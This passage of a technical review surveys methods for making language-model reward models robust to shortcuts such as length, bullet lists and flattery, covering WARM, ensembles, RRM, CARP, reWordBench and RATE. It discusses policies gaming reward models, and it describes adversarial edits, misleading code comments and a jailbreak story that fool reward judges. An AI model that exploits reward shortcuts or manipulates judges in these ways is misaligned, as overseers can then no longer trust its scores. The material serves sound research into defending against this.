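Ramé and colleagues chose which reward models to average by their accuracy on the out-of-distribution comparisons. Accuracy was lower when they averaged models in a random order instead. To copy this procedure, a developer needs a labelled set of summaries from policies unlike those in the training data. All the experiments concern one task, summarising Reddit posts, in which reward models are especially prone to using length as a shortcut.

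Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, WARM will probably do the same, and that removing such a bias may require other methods.

### How well prediction ensembles work

Since WARM approximates an ensemble, experiments with ensembles are useful evidence about its limits. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

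- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores.

Suppose all five reward models score one response at 2, while four of them score another at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6. Both responses have a mean score of 2, so training a policy on the mean does not favor the first. Using the lowest score instead gives 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 2 and 0. These two rules prevent a policy from gaining reward through one reward model's mistake, whereas the mean only reduces the gain.

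The team followed the gold-reward design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and reward models of up to 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, with or without label noise. Taking the mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which limited the policy's improvement. Going from three to four reward models helped noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference.

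This is a mixed result for WARM, because it approximates the mean, the weakest of the three combination rules. A merged network returns a single score, so it can't penalise disagreement between the reward models. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say the mean often does about as well as more complex rules, citing a December 2023 study that used human preference data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated two sources of variation among reward models, pre-training and fine-tuning. They pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences. That gave 25 reward models per size and task. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard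 deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pre-training chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

Reward models with the same pre-training shared more of their mistakes. When one of them selected the best of N responses, others from the same pre-trained network also overrated its choice, while those from a different one scored it much lower. Ensembles of five also did better when their members differed in pre-training. For best-of-N on summaries, the policy's win rate against its starting point was 85.3% on average with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with one whose members differed in pre-training. Taking the mean of the rewards was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them.

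WARM can't average reward models that were pre-trained separately, because linear mode connectivity requires shared pre-training. Separately pre-trained models would correct each other's errors best, so a developer who chooses WARM because it takes less compute to run gives up the better kind of ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues also ran into a practical problem with taking the lowest score. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so one reward model may score every response to a prompt ten points higher than another does without affecting its training loss. The lower score would then always come from the second model. The team added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the scores for the two responses in each pair towards zero. The plain mean doesn't need this correction, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't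 change their ranking.

### Shortcuts that survive in every ensemble

Even the ensembles with varied pre-training did not stop the policies from exploiting shortcuts that their members shared. Eisenstein and colleagues followed several features of the responses as training went on:

- On a dialogue task, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that form.
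- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims has less to get wrong.

The list format is the most instructive of these examples. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, so searching the labels for a preference for lists would have revealed none. Yet three of the five reward models led their policies to the list format when used alone, and so did the ensemble of all five. The other two models evidently didn't favor lists in the same way, but the mean reward still did. In the simplified model of Ramé and colleagues, such a feature would have p = 0.6, and weight averaging would cut its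 weight from 0.6 to 0.36, which might have helped if the five networks had shared their pre-training.

By contrast, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but length grew substantially under both the ensemble and its members. Both theories in this section predict that averaging will do little to limit this growth.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how ensembles estimate uncertainty. Ensemble members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad. But reinforcement learning moves the policy far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, leaving no disagreement to warn of the error.

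The team also evaluated policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the small ones, and with PaLM 2, which had not seen that data. PaLM 2 detected more exploitation. An evaluator that shares training data with the reward models can therefore make a policy look better than it is, which is a reason to be cautious about the win rates reported for WARM.

Reward models often learn the same shortcuts because they share training data, so averaging models trained on different data could help. Ramé and colleagues suggest an extension in which each reward model learns from a different group of labellers. If only some groups favour bullet points, only some of the models will learn that preference, and averaging can weaken it. They did not test the idea, and it would not remove a preference that all the groups share.

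### Use in released models and later merging methods

Google DeepMind used an improved version of WARM in the reinforcement learning stage of its open-weight Gemma 3 models, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The averaged reward models were trained on human feedback and were used alongside rewards that a program can check, based on the results of running code and the known answers to mathematics problems. The report's description doesn't give the number of reward models averaged, explain the improvements or compare the result with a single reward model. It shows that the method is practical for a 27-billion-parameter policy, but gives no evidence of how many shortcuts the averaging removed.

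It is unclear whether the practice has continued. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before answering. The report's account of instruction tuning doesn't mention reward models.

Other researchers have looked for ways to get variety with less compute than separate training runs need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers on a common body and treats their scores as an ensemble, which adds very little compute. In PPO experiments with a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this reduced over-optimisation compared with a single output layer. But the three scores all depend on the same internal features, so if the body represents length well and accuracy poorly, none of the output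 layers has good information about accuracy.

*UMM-RM* (2025) averages weights within a single reward model. The model is a mixture of experts: some of its layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, one of which is shared. After training, the method averages the experts in each of these layers into a single sub-network, so the final reward model has an ordinary architecture and needs no extra compute to run. The shared expert's coefficient in the average is fixed in advance. The method learns the other coefficients from a separate set of preference pairs while all other parameters stay frozen.

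Unlike WARM, which weights every run equally, this method learns the weights. This could reduce the influence of an expert that relies on a shortcut, if the shortcut leads to wrong predictions on the calibration pairs. But if the people who labelled those pairs also preferred long answers, the procedure would favour experts that reward length. According to the paper, averaging the experts may reduce variance when their errors are diverse enough, possibly while adding bias.

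Merging is also used in methods without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and the change in a response's probability serves as its reward. Ramé and colleagues point out that averaging the weights of several DPO policies is therefore equivalent in theory to averaging reward models. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) takes a weighted average of policies over repeated rounds of DPO, on the grounds that a single model under continuous optimisation can become too specialised in one direction. Developers can also average reward models from successive rounds of RLHF, each trained on responses from a different policy.

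## Pairing responses with prompts they do not answer

Averaging can't remove a shortcut that every run learns from the shared training data, so the next method changes the data. In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) pair prompts with responses taken from elsewhere in the dataset. For example, they might put an answer about kettles under a question about leaves. They label the mismatched answer as worse than any answer written for that question. When neither response answers the prompt, they label the pair as a tie.

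The method assumes that a reward model's preference for bullet points does not depend on the prompt. A model with this preference will favour a bulleted response even when it is off-topic, which is an error under the new labels. The method therefore treats a feature as spurious if it depends only on the responses.

### Why ordinary preference pairs are not enough

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses determine a signal S, which measures how much better the first response answers the prompt. The responses alone determine A, which covers what the paper calls artefacts, such as length, bold type and stock phrases. An arrow runs from S to the preference label. Another may run from A to the label, but a good reward model should behave as if it doesn't.

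Ordinary training may be unable to tell. Suppose the probability that the first response wins is

P = σ(β_S · S + β_A · A)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry function and the two coefficients say how much each part counts. If the better answer is always longer by a matching amount, so that A = S in every pair, then β_S = 1 and β_A = 0 give exactly the same predictions as β_S = 0 and β_A = 1. More data of this kind won't help, because every pair fits both settings equally well. The correlation in real data is weaker, but a reward model can still lower its loss by counting words.

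A reward model can learn to tell the chosen response from the rejected one without reading the prompt, because both responses in an ordinary pair were written for the same prompt. There is some evidence that reward models do this. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting the problem statement barely changed reward scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that ordinary training widens the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses without accounting for the prompt. It splits the reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't, and uses the second part to decide which training pairs to prioritize.

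### The new pairs in an example

Take two prompts. One asks how to descale a kettle, and has a chosen answer K1 with bullet points and a rejected answer K2 in plain prose. The other asks why leaves change colour, and has a chosen answer L1 with bullet points and a rejected answer L2 in plain prose. In the original data, K1 beats K2 and L1 beats L2, so bullet points win every time. Mixing the examples gives ten new pairs:

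| Under the kettle prompt | Under the leaf prompt | The response with bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| K1 beats L1 | L1 beats K1 | both have them |
| K1 beats L2 | L1 beats K2 | wins |
| K2 beats L1 | L2 beats K1 | loses |
| K2 beats L2 | L2 beats K2 | neither has them |
| L1 ties with L2 | K1 ties with K2 | ties |

Of the twelve original and added pairs, eight now have bullet points in only one response. The bulleted response wins four of these, loses two and ties two. If a tie counts as half a win, the accuracy of a rule that always picks the bulleted response has fallen from 100% to 62.5%. Length also becomes less predictive of winning, because a long answer that wins under its own prompt also loses under other prompts.

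K2 lost its original comparison, but the new labels rank it above both leaf answers under the kettle prompt. These labels assume that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that it usually is, because a language model generated it for that prompt.

The actual procedure shuffles the dataset twice, so each example gets two random partners instead of one. Each prompt then has six responses, which form 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, eight compare an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and six are ties. If bullet points had won every original pair, a rule that always picks bullet points would now score 56% on the pairs that are not ties.

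### Filtering out the easy pairs

The original training set had about 700,000 pairs from eight public sources, so the full augmentation would add nearly 10 million. Liu and colleagues expected most of the new pairs to be too easy for a model to learn anything from. They first trained an ordinary reward model on the original data, then ran it on a random half of the new pairs and kept only those where the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. For example, they dropped a pair if the model gave the on-topic answer a 95% chance of winning, but kept it if the model gave 70%. They kept a tie if the model gave either response a chance of 70% or more.

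Adding back the original data brought the total to 2.4 million pairs, so about 1.7 million of the roughly 4.9 million pairs checked, or around a third, must have passed the filter.

Besides saving compute, the filter probably selects the cases the ordinary model got wrong, such as when it scored a long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question above a short answer to the right one. This would explain why, in the paper's analysis of length, the chosen responses in the final set were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. In the original data, the chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs, and random mixing alone should make the new pairs roughly even.

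### Accuracy and trained policies

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, into a pairwise ranking model. It reads the prompt and both responses together and gives the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each response separately. Training on the augmented data raised its average accuracy over the four RewardBench categories from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain came from Chat Hard (51.54% to 65.57%) and Safety (78.54% to 83.90%), while Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The team suggests that mathematics and code suffer less from artefacts to begin with, and that one could use other rewards there, such as checking against a known answer.

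To test how the reward models affect a policy, the team sampled five responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, used each reward model to select the best and worst, and trained a policy on those pairs with DPO. They also ran best-of-N sampling. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judge compares each policy's answers with GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate uses a regression to remove the effect of length on the judge's choices.

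| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | best of 8 | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| RRM | best of 8 | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | best of 64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM | best of 64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
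| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

The DPO policies were also tested on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades out of 10. The policy trained with RRM scored 8.31, compared with 7.27 for the one trained with the ordinary reward model.

The length-controlled win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49% mostly because the policy won slightly more often with answers 29% shorter. Its raw win rate rose by only about two points. This is a real improvement, and the kind to hope for if the ordinary reward model had been over-rewarding length, but it is weaker evidence about other shortcuts. *ODIN*, which targets only length, achieved most of the same gain in length-controlled win rate and scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, with 8.39. The evidence for a wider effect is RRM's lead over *ODIN* in both win rates and the best-of-64 result, where the raw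 win rate rose by more than five points.

The optimisation in these experiments is also fairly weak. Best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, and the paper has no PPO runs and no gold-reward curve. We therefore can't tell from the results whether RRM delays over-optimisation.

### Tests with planted features

A more direct test is to plant a shortcut and see whether the reward model learns it. Liu and colleagues added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and to none of the rejected ones. They trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on this data. Then they sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, added the prefix to each with a probability between 5% and 50%, and counted how often the response each reward model selected had the prefix.

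A reward model that is unaffected by the prefix should select responses with it about as often as they occur. One that always ranks these responses highest will select one whenever any candidate has the prefix. If 5% of responses have it, that happens 34% of the time with 8 candidates and 96% with 64. The RRM selected responses with the prefix less often than the ordinary model did. In a second experiment, the team put some chosen responses in bold and added an emoji to others, and the RRM again selected responses with the emoji less often than the ordinary model did.

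These features are an ideal case for the method because they are the same for every prompt and the experimenters assigned them at random, so they carry no information about quality.

### Does the lesson carry over to on-topic answers?

The paper includes a short proof that training on the original and the new pairs removes the arrow from the artefacts to the label. I don't think the proof establishes this. As a counterexample, a reward model could give a fixed low score to any response that doesn't answer the prompt, and score the rest on quality plus a bonus for bullet points. This model would get every new pair right, since on-topic responses beat off-topic ones and off-topic ones tie, but the bonus would still lower its loss on the original pairs. A policy in training writes almost only on-topic answers, so it could exploit the bonus fully.

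The experiments suggest that trained networks don't usually behave this way. All the candidates in the best-of-N tests were written for their prompts, and RRM still chose shorter ones with fewer planted prefixes, so something learned from off-topic responses carried over to on-topic ones. But the evidence for this is only empirical, and the carry-over could fail for a feature that is easier for a network to treat separately in the two cases.

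The result for ties is another sign that the theory is incomplete. Suppose a reward model scores relevance and bullet points separately and adds the two scores. Once relevance is worth much more than bullet points, the model ranks every on-topic answer above the off-topic one it is paired with. Those pairs then hardly reduce the bonus for bullet points any further, and only the ties still do. Ties should therefore matter a great deal, yet leaving them out lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by less than a point and raised the MT-Bench score to 8.44. Perhaps the filter compensates for their absence by supplying so many pairs in which an attractive off-topic answer is the rejected one.

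### Relevance, flattery and safety

Reward models may not need much help to reject a randomly chosen response, because it is usually about a different subject from the prompt. In *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how reward scores vary across prompts, the match between a response and its own prompt was the largest term in the scores, 4 to 18 times as large as the effect of which response was scored. This is compatible with what Xu and colleagues found, since a worked solution still looks like a solution to something when its problem is deleted, but is plainly out of place under the wrong problem.

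So the reward model may learn more about relevance than quality from the new pairs. The authors address this mainly with the filter, and they suggest matching the artefacts of the two responses as future work. The benchmark gains don't fully settle whether the problem remains. RewardBench's Chat Hard category, where RRM improved most, includes the subset described earlier in which the wrong response answers a similar but different prompt, and the augmentation trains the model on a similar task.

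Cues that depend on the prompt are harder to handle. RRM can treat generic praise like a stock phrase, because it fits any prompt. But suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a response agrees. An answer from another example won't mention Sydney, so the new pairs never show an agreeable answer losing to a more honest one. They may even reinforce a preference for agreement, because taking up the user's claim is a sign that a response is on-topic.

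A similar distinction applies to confidence. A confident tone doesn't depend on the prompt, so the augmentation should weaken any fixed bonus for it. Whether the confidence is justified depends on the question and the facts, and a reward model that has stopped rewarding the tone still hasn't learned to penalise confident mistakes.

The definition can also misclassify a real merit as an artefact. A response with instructions for making a weapon is worse than a harmless one under almost any prompt, but if both are off-topic, RRM labels them as a tie. It can also label an unsafe rejected response as better than a safe off-topic one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems in an appendix. They propose removing such pairs with a separate safety model, or having a language model check the labels against rules on safety, style and factual accuracy, but leave this for future work.

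### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tie the reward to the prompt without adding mismatched pairs. Their method, CARP, measures how well one could guess the prompt from the response alone. Compliments and padding could go with any prompt, so they shouldn't make the prompt easier to guess.

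The team first converts each response into a sparse list of features, taken from the internal activations of Llama-3-8B. A linear decoder then learns to predict the model's internal representation of the prompt from that list. Its training data has 20,000 prompts with four responses each, mostly from different language models, so that the decoder relies on what the four have in common and not on anyone's style. The decoder's squared error, e, then enters the reward model's loss:

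−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · [e(chosen) − e(rejected)])

If the chosen response points to the prompt more clearly than the rejected one does, the term in brackets is negative, and the reward model needs a wider gap between their rewards to reach the same loss. If the rejected response points to the prompt more clearly, a smaller gap is enough, so a label that may reflect style has less influence. In the ideal case, the result is the ordinary reward minus k times the error.

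In tests on 300 preference pairs, the decoder favoured the original response over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It favoured the chosen response over the rejected one 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder adds information missing from the labels. It also means that fit to the prompt barely helps to identify the better of two on-topic answers, which supports the worry about relevance and quality.

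CARP raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 83.22% to 86.83%, weighted by the number of pairs. The paper compared values of k on RewardBench itself, so this figure is probably slightly too high. In best-of-8 sampling, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.31% to 49.94%. In a smaller but more telling test, a language model lengthened answers by either staying on the subject or drifting slightly away from it. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher only 50% of the time, compared with 64.2% for CARP. Slight drift is evidently much harder to detect than a response to a random other prompt, which is the only kind of mismatch in RRM's pairs.

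Lu and colleagues also trained their own version of RRM for comparison. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, from adding RRM's pairs:

| Category | Liu and colleagues, 9B | Liu and colleagues, 2B | Lu and colleagues, 9B | Lu and colleagues, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.3 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Chat Hard | +14.0 | +6.5 | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Safety | +5.4 | 0.0 | −8.8 | −14.3 |
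| Reasoning | −4.0 | −2.2 | +8.5 | +13.3 |
| Average | +3.5 | +1.2 | +1.3 | 0.0 |

Only the gain on Chat Hard appears in all four columns. The changes in Safety and Reasoning each reverse direction between the two teams' results, which casts doubt on the RRM paper's explanation for its loss on Reasoning. The setups differ in that Lu and colleagues used a tenth as many original pairs, used a reward model that scores each response separately, and handled ties by penalising the squared difference between the two scores. Ties may have caused the large fall in Safety by teaching the reward model that safe and unsafe responses are equally good, but nobody has isolated that cause.

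CARP has trouble with safety because a harmful request is often harder to infer from a refusal than from an answer that complies. The team switches the extra term off when the chosen response fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one, which affects about 7% of the training data. The 9B model still lost 1.5 points on Safety. The team also warns that the method may reward answers that are on-topic but false, since "The capital of Australia is Sydney" identifies the question as well as the correct answer does.

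## Training on rewrites that should not change the score

RRM trains a reward model on off-topic responses, which a trained policy rarely produces. Rewriting a response avoids this problem because the new version still answers the prompt. If a response and its paraphrase mean the same thing, a good reward model should give them about the same score. A large gap suggests that the model relies on a spurious feature.

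### How rewording affects leading reward models

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the better response ahead. They compare rankings and not raw scores, because many edits affect quality slightly. Quotation marks around a response make it uglier, for instance, but if both responses have them, the better one should still win. The edits fall into three groups:

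- Controlled edits follow a template. Examples are adding quotation marks or a made-up Twitter handle, or copying the chosen response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- Naturalistic edits imitate the noise of real use, with paraphrases by Llama-3-70B, repeated translation into Spanish and back, typos, and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets.
- Targeted edits apply to Python code, mathematics answers or harmful requests.

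The team tested ten of the public models ranked highest on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven score each response, and three are language models that read both responses and pick one. The table shows the accuracy of one model of each kind before and after some of the edits.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward 8B (scores) | Skywork-Critic 70B (picks) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
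| One letter deleted in 30% of words | 91% → 88% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Chosen response copied into the prompt | 91% → 82% | 95% → 81% |
| Lookalike letters | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Mathematics answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

The misleading code comments lowered the accuracy of eight of the ten models to below 50%. When both programs had the comment "# bad", most of the models did about as well as before, so the contrast between the comments must have misled them. One jailbreak prompt, a story about an amoral chatbot, cut a 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety items from 91% to 8%.

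Swapping the formats exposed a shortcut in RewardBench. In its mathematics items, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading, so a reward model could score well by looking for the box. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

Some of the falls are not good evidence of a shortcut. Two of the edits encode the prompt in a simple cipher, which mainly tests whether the model can decode it, and deleting a word can change what a sentence means. The falls on paraphrases, answer formats and code comments are stronger evidence. Srivastava and colleagues later used the benchmark to compare Crome with RRM.

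### Penalising the gap between two scores

To train a sturdier reward model, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates responses on several scales. With s for the rating, y for the response and ỹ for its paraphrase, the loss for each example is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the rating. It replaces the Bradley–Terry loss because HelpSteer2 supplies ratings. The second term penalises any gap between the two scores, and the team set its weight, α, to 10. If the rating is 3, the original scores 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.6, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 3.6, so almost all of the training signal goes towards closing the gap. One could add the same penalty to a Bradley–Terry loss.

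A simpler alternative is to add the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same rating, s. The two squared errors sum to 2(m − s)² + d²/2, where m is the mean of the two scores and d is the gap between them. This also penalises the gap, but only a quarter as heavily as the error in the mean. The team trained a reward model each way and compared both with ordinary training. The table gives accuracy before and after the edits, averaged over all the edits.

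| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the penalty roughly halved the fall in accuracy caused by the edits, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point drop in accuracy on the unedited items; accuracy on the edited ones rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one even on the edited items. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on edited items is the better guide to quality, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. By that measure, the method helps in three of the four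 categories.

The benefit carried over from paraphrases to other edits, although unevenly. On Chat Hard, the penalty barely changed the drop in accuracy on paraphrases (from 6.6 points to 6.4), but it reduced the average drop on all other edits from 17.1 points to 8.9. Perhaps the penalty mostly makes the score less sensitive to small changes of any kind. That would explain both the benefit on other edits and the lower accuracy on unedited items, where right and wrong answers may also differ only slightly.

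A reward model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty, so stability tests need to be paired with sensitivity tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* runs both on language-model judges, checking whether scores stay stable when an edit preserves meaning and change when it doesn't. None of the four judges in its preliminary experiments was consistently reliable.

Wu and colleagues also used the penalised model to choose the best of 64 responses, and to fine-tune a policy on responses chosen that way. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the results to those from the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. To check that length was not the cause, they kept only pairs whose lengths were within three tokens of each other. The win rates were then 58% and 57% for best-of-64 on two sets of prompts, and 52% for the fine-tuned policy. Each of these figures comes from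 only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% can't be distinguished from an even split. The same Llama model wrote the paraphrases, so a judge from another family would have made the result more convincing.

### What a paraphrase leaves in place

Llama was instructed to paraphrase each response "while maintaining the style", so a long answer stays long, a bulleted answer keeps its bullets, and a flattering answer stays flattering. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points per standard deviation of length. If the original and the paraphrase are equally long, both get the same bonus, so the bonus creates no gap between their scores for the penalty to reduce.

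So the method can weaken shortcuts based on spelling, word choice and phrasing, but it does not directly address length, layout or tone, which policies are known to exploit. Removing those shortcuts requires rewrites that deliberately change only the feature in question, and these are hard to produce.

A language model told to shorten an answer on how to change a tyre might cut the advice to loosen the nuts before jacking up the car. The shorter answer would be worse, so a reward model should score it lower. Training the reward model to score both answers the same would teach it to ignore a missing step.

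Lengthening causes the same problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length rewrites with a one-sentence answer on the benefits of exercise. The longer version is wordier, but it also adds a suggestion to jog for at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of resistance training. Someone who prefers it may just want the extra advice.

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

When language models rewrite a response, they also make changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting typos and tidying the layout. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) keeps these changes from distorting a measurement by rewriting a response to change one attribute, then rewriting the result to change it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both have been through the rewriter, so the unrequested changes should affect them equally.

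In one of their tests, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The team added typos to 30% of the words in the reviews that did start with one. GPT-4o then rewrote each review, and a public reward model scored every version:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see…") | yes | yes | −7.6 |
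| Rewrite ("Great to see…") | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite ("It was great to see…") | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel changes the score by −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. The typos caused the 2.0-point difference. As the team put typos into more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

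The correction also changes the estimated effect of length. One original answer in the paper is a roughly typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives, which a different reward model scored at 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and that version scored 0.163 after being shortened again. Comparing the longer version with the original gives a length effect of 0.040, while comparing it with the shortened version gives 0.010.

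Reber and colleagues prove that the average over many responses converges on the true effect under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their contribution to the reward must be additive. Typo corrections fit the first assumption well, but changes of content don't, because lengthening tends to add facts and shortening tends to remove them. The double rewrite can't cancel that difference, so some of the remaining 0.010 could be a fair reward for added detail.

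Across several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects for length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Fein and colleagues, however, changed reward models' choices by padding answers already known to be correct, so the suggestion is too strong as a general conclusion. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust the correlation between length and reward as a measure of how much a model relies on length. One reward model designed to fix several biases, including length, improved less when measured with the double rewrite than it had seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity instead.

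Some attributes also make no sense for some responses. When GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

### Pairs aimed at named cues

RATE only measures reward models, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them on rewrites that add a specific cue. They took preference pairs in which neither response showed the cue (for length, they counted the shorter response as free of it) and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned four public reward models to score the unchanged chosen response above the rewritten one, using 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue and adding 250 ordinary examples for list structure and for jargon.

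The table gives the change in percentage points on the controlled test pairs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Cue | How often the reward model picks the version with more of the cue | How often it disagrees with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
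| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

After training, the reward models chose answers with each cue less often, but they moved clearly closer to people's judgements only on vagueness and jargon. Before training, they had already favoured sycophantic answers less than people did and structured answers about as much, so there was no excess to remove. How much a reward model favours flattery depends heavily on its training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted a sycophantic phrase in part of a training set and found that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model was vulnerable to it, particularly when the phrase was common.

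Training on pairs in which only the rejected response has the cue can also overcorrect. Suppose the chosen response leads by 1 point on quality and the reward model adds w points for the cue. The loss is then −log σ(1 − w), which falls from 0.47 at w = 0.5 to 0.31 at w = 0 and 0.13 at w = −1. Training on these pairs alone therefore pushes the model to penalize the cue rather than ignore it. A penalty on the gap between the two versions' scores, as in *reWordBench*, would have its minimum at w = 0. Adding pairs in which the better response has the cue would also help, because they push w up.

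The lesson of RATE also applies here. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites for their test pairs, but in the training pairs GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by penalizing GPT-4o's phrasing. The test would not reveal this, because GPT-4o wrote both responses in each test pair. Having GPT-4o rewrite the chosen response neutrally before training would remove the difference.

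*RewardExplainer* uses the same kind of pair, but instead of starting from a fixed list of cues, it trains a language model to suggest in plain words what a given reward model rewards. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. For one target reward model, training on the results of this test raised the pass rate from about 32% to between 44% and 48%, so more than half of the suggestions still failed. The method then collects behaviours that seem unrelated to quality, writes them into rejected responses, and discards any pair in which the chosen response is no longer better. The paper reports that fine-tuning on these pairs reduced reward hacking on dedicated benchmarks and largely preserved the reward model's general ability to judge answers. The method can catch cues that no researcher thought of, but only if a language model notices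 them and judges them irrelevant.

### What happens to the other cues

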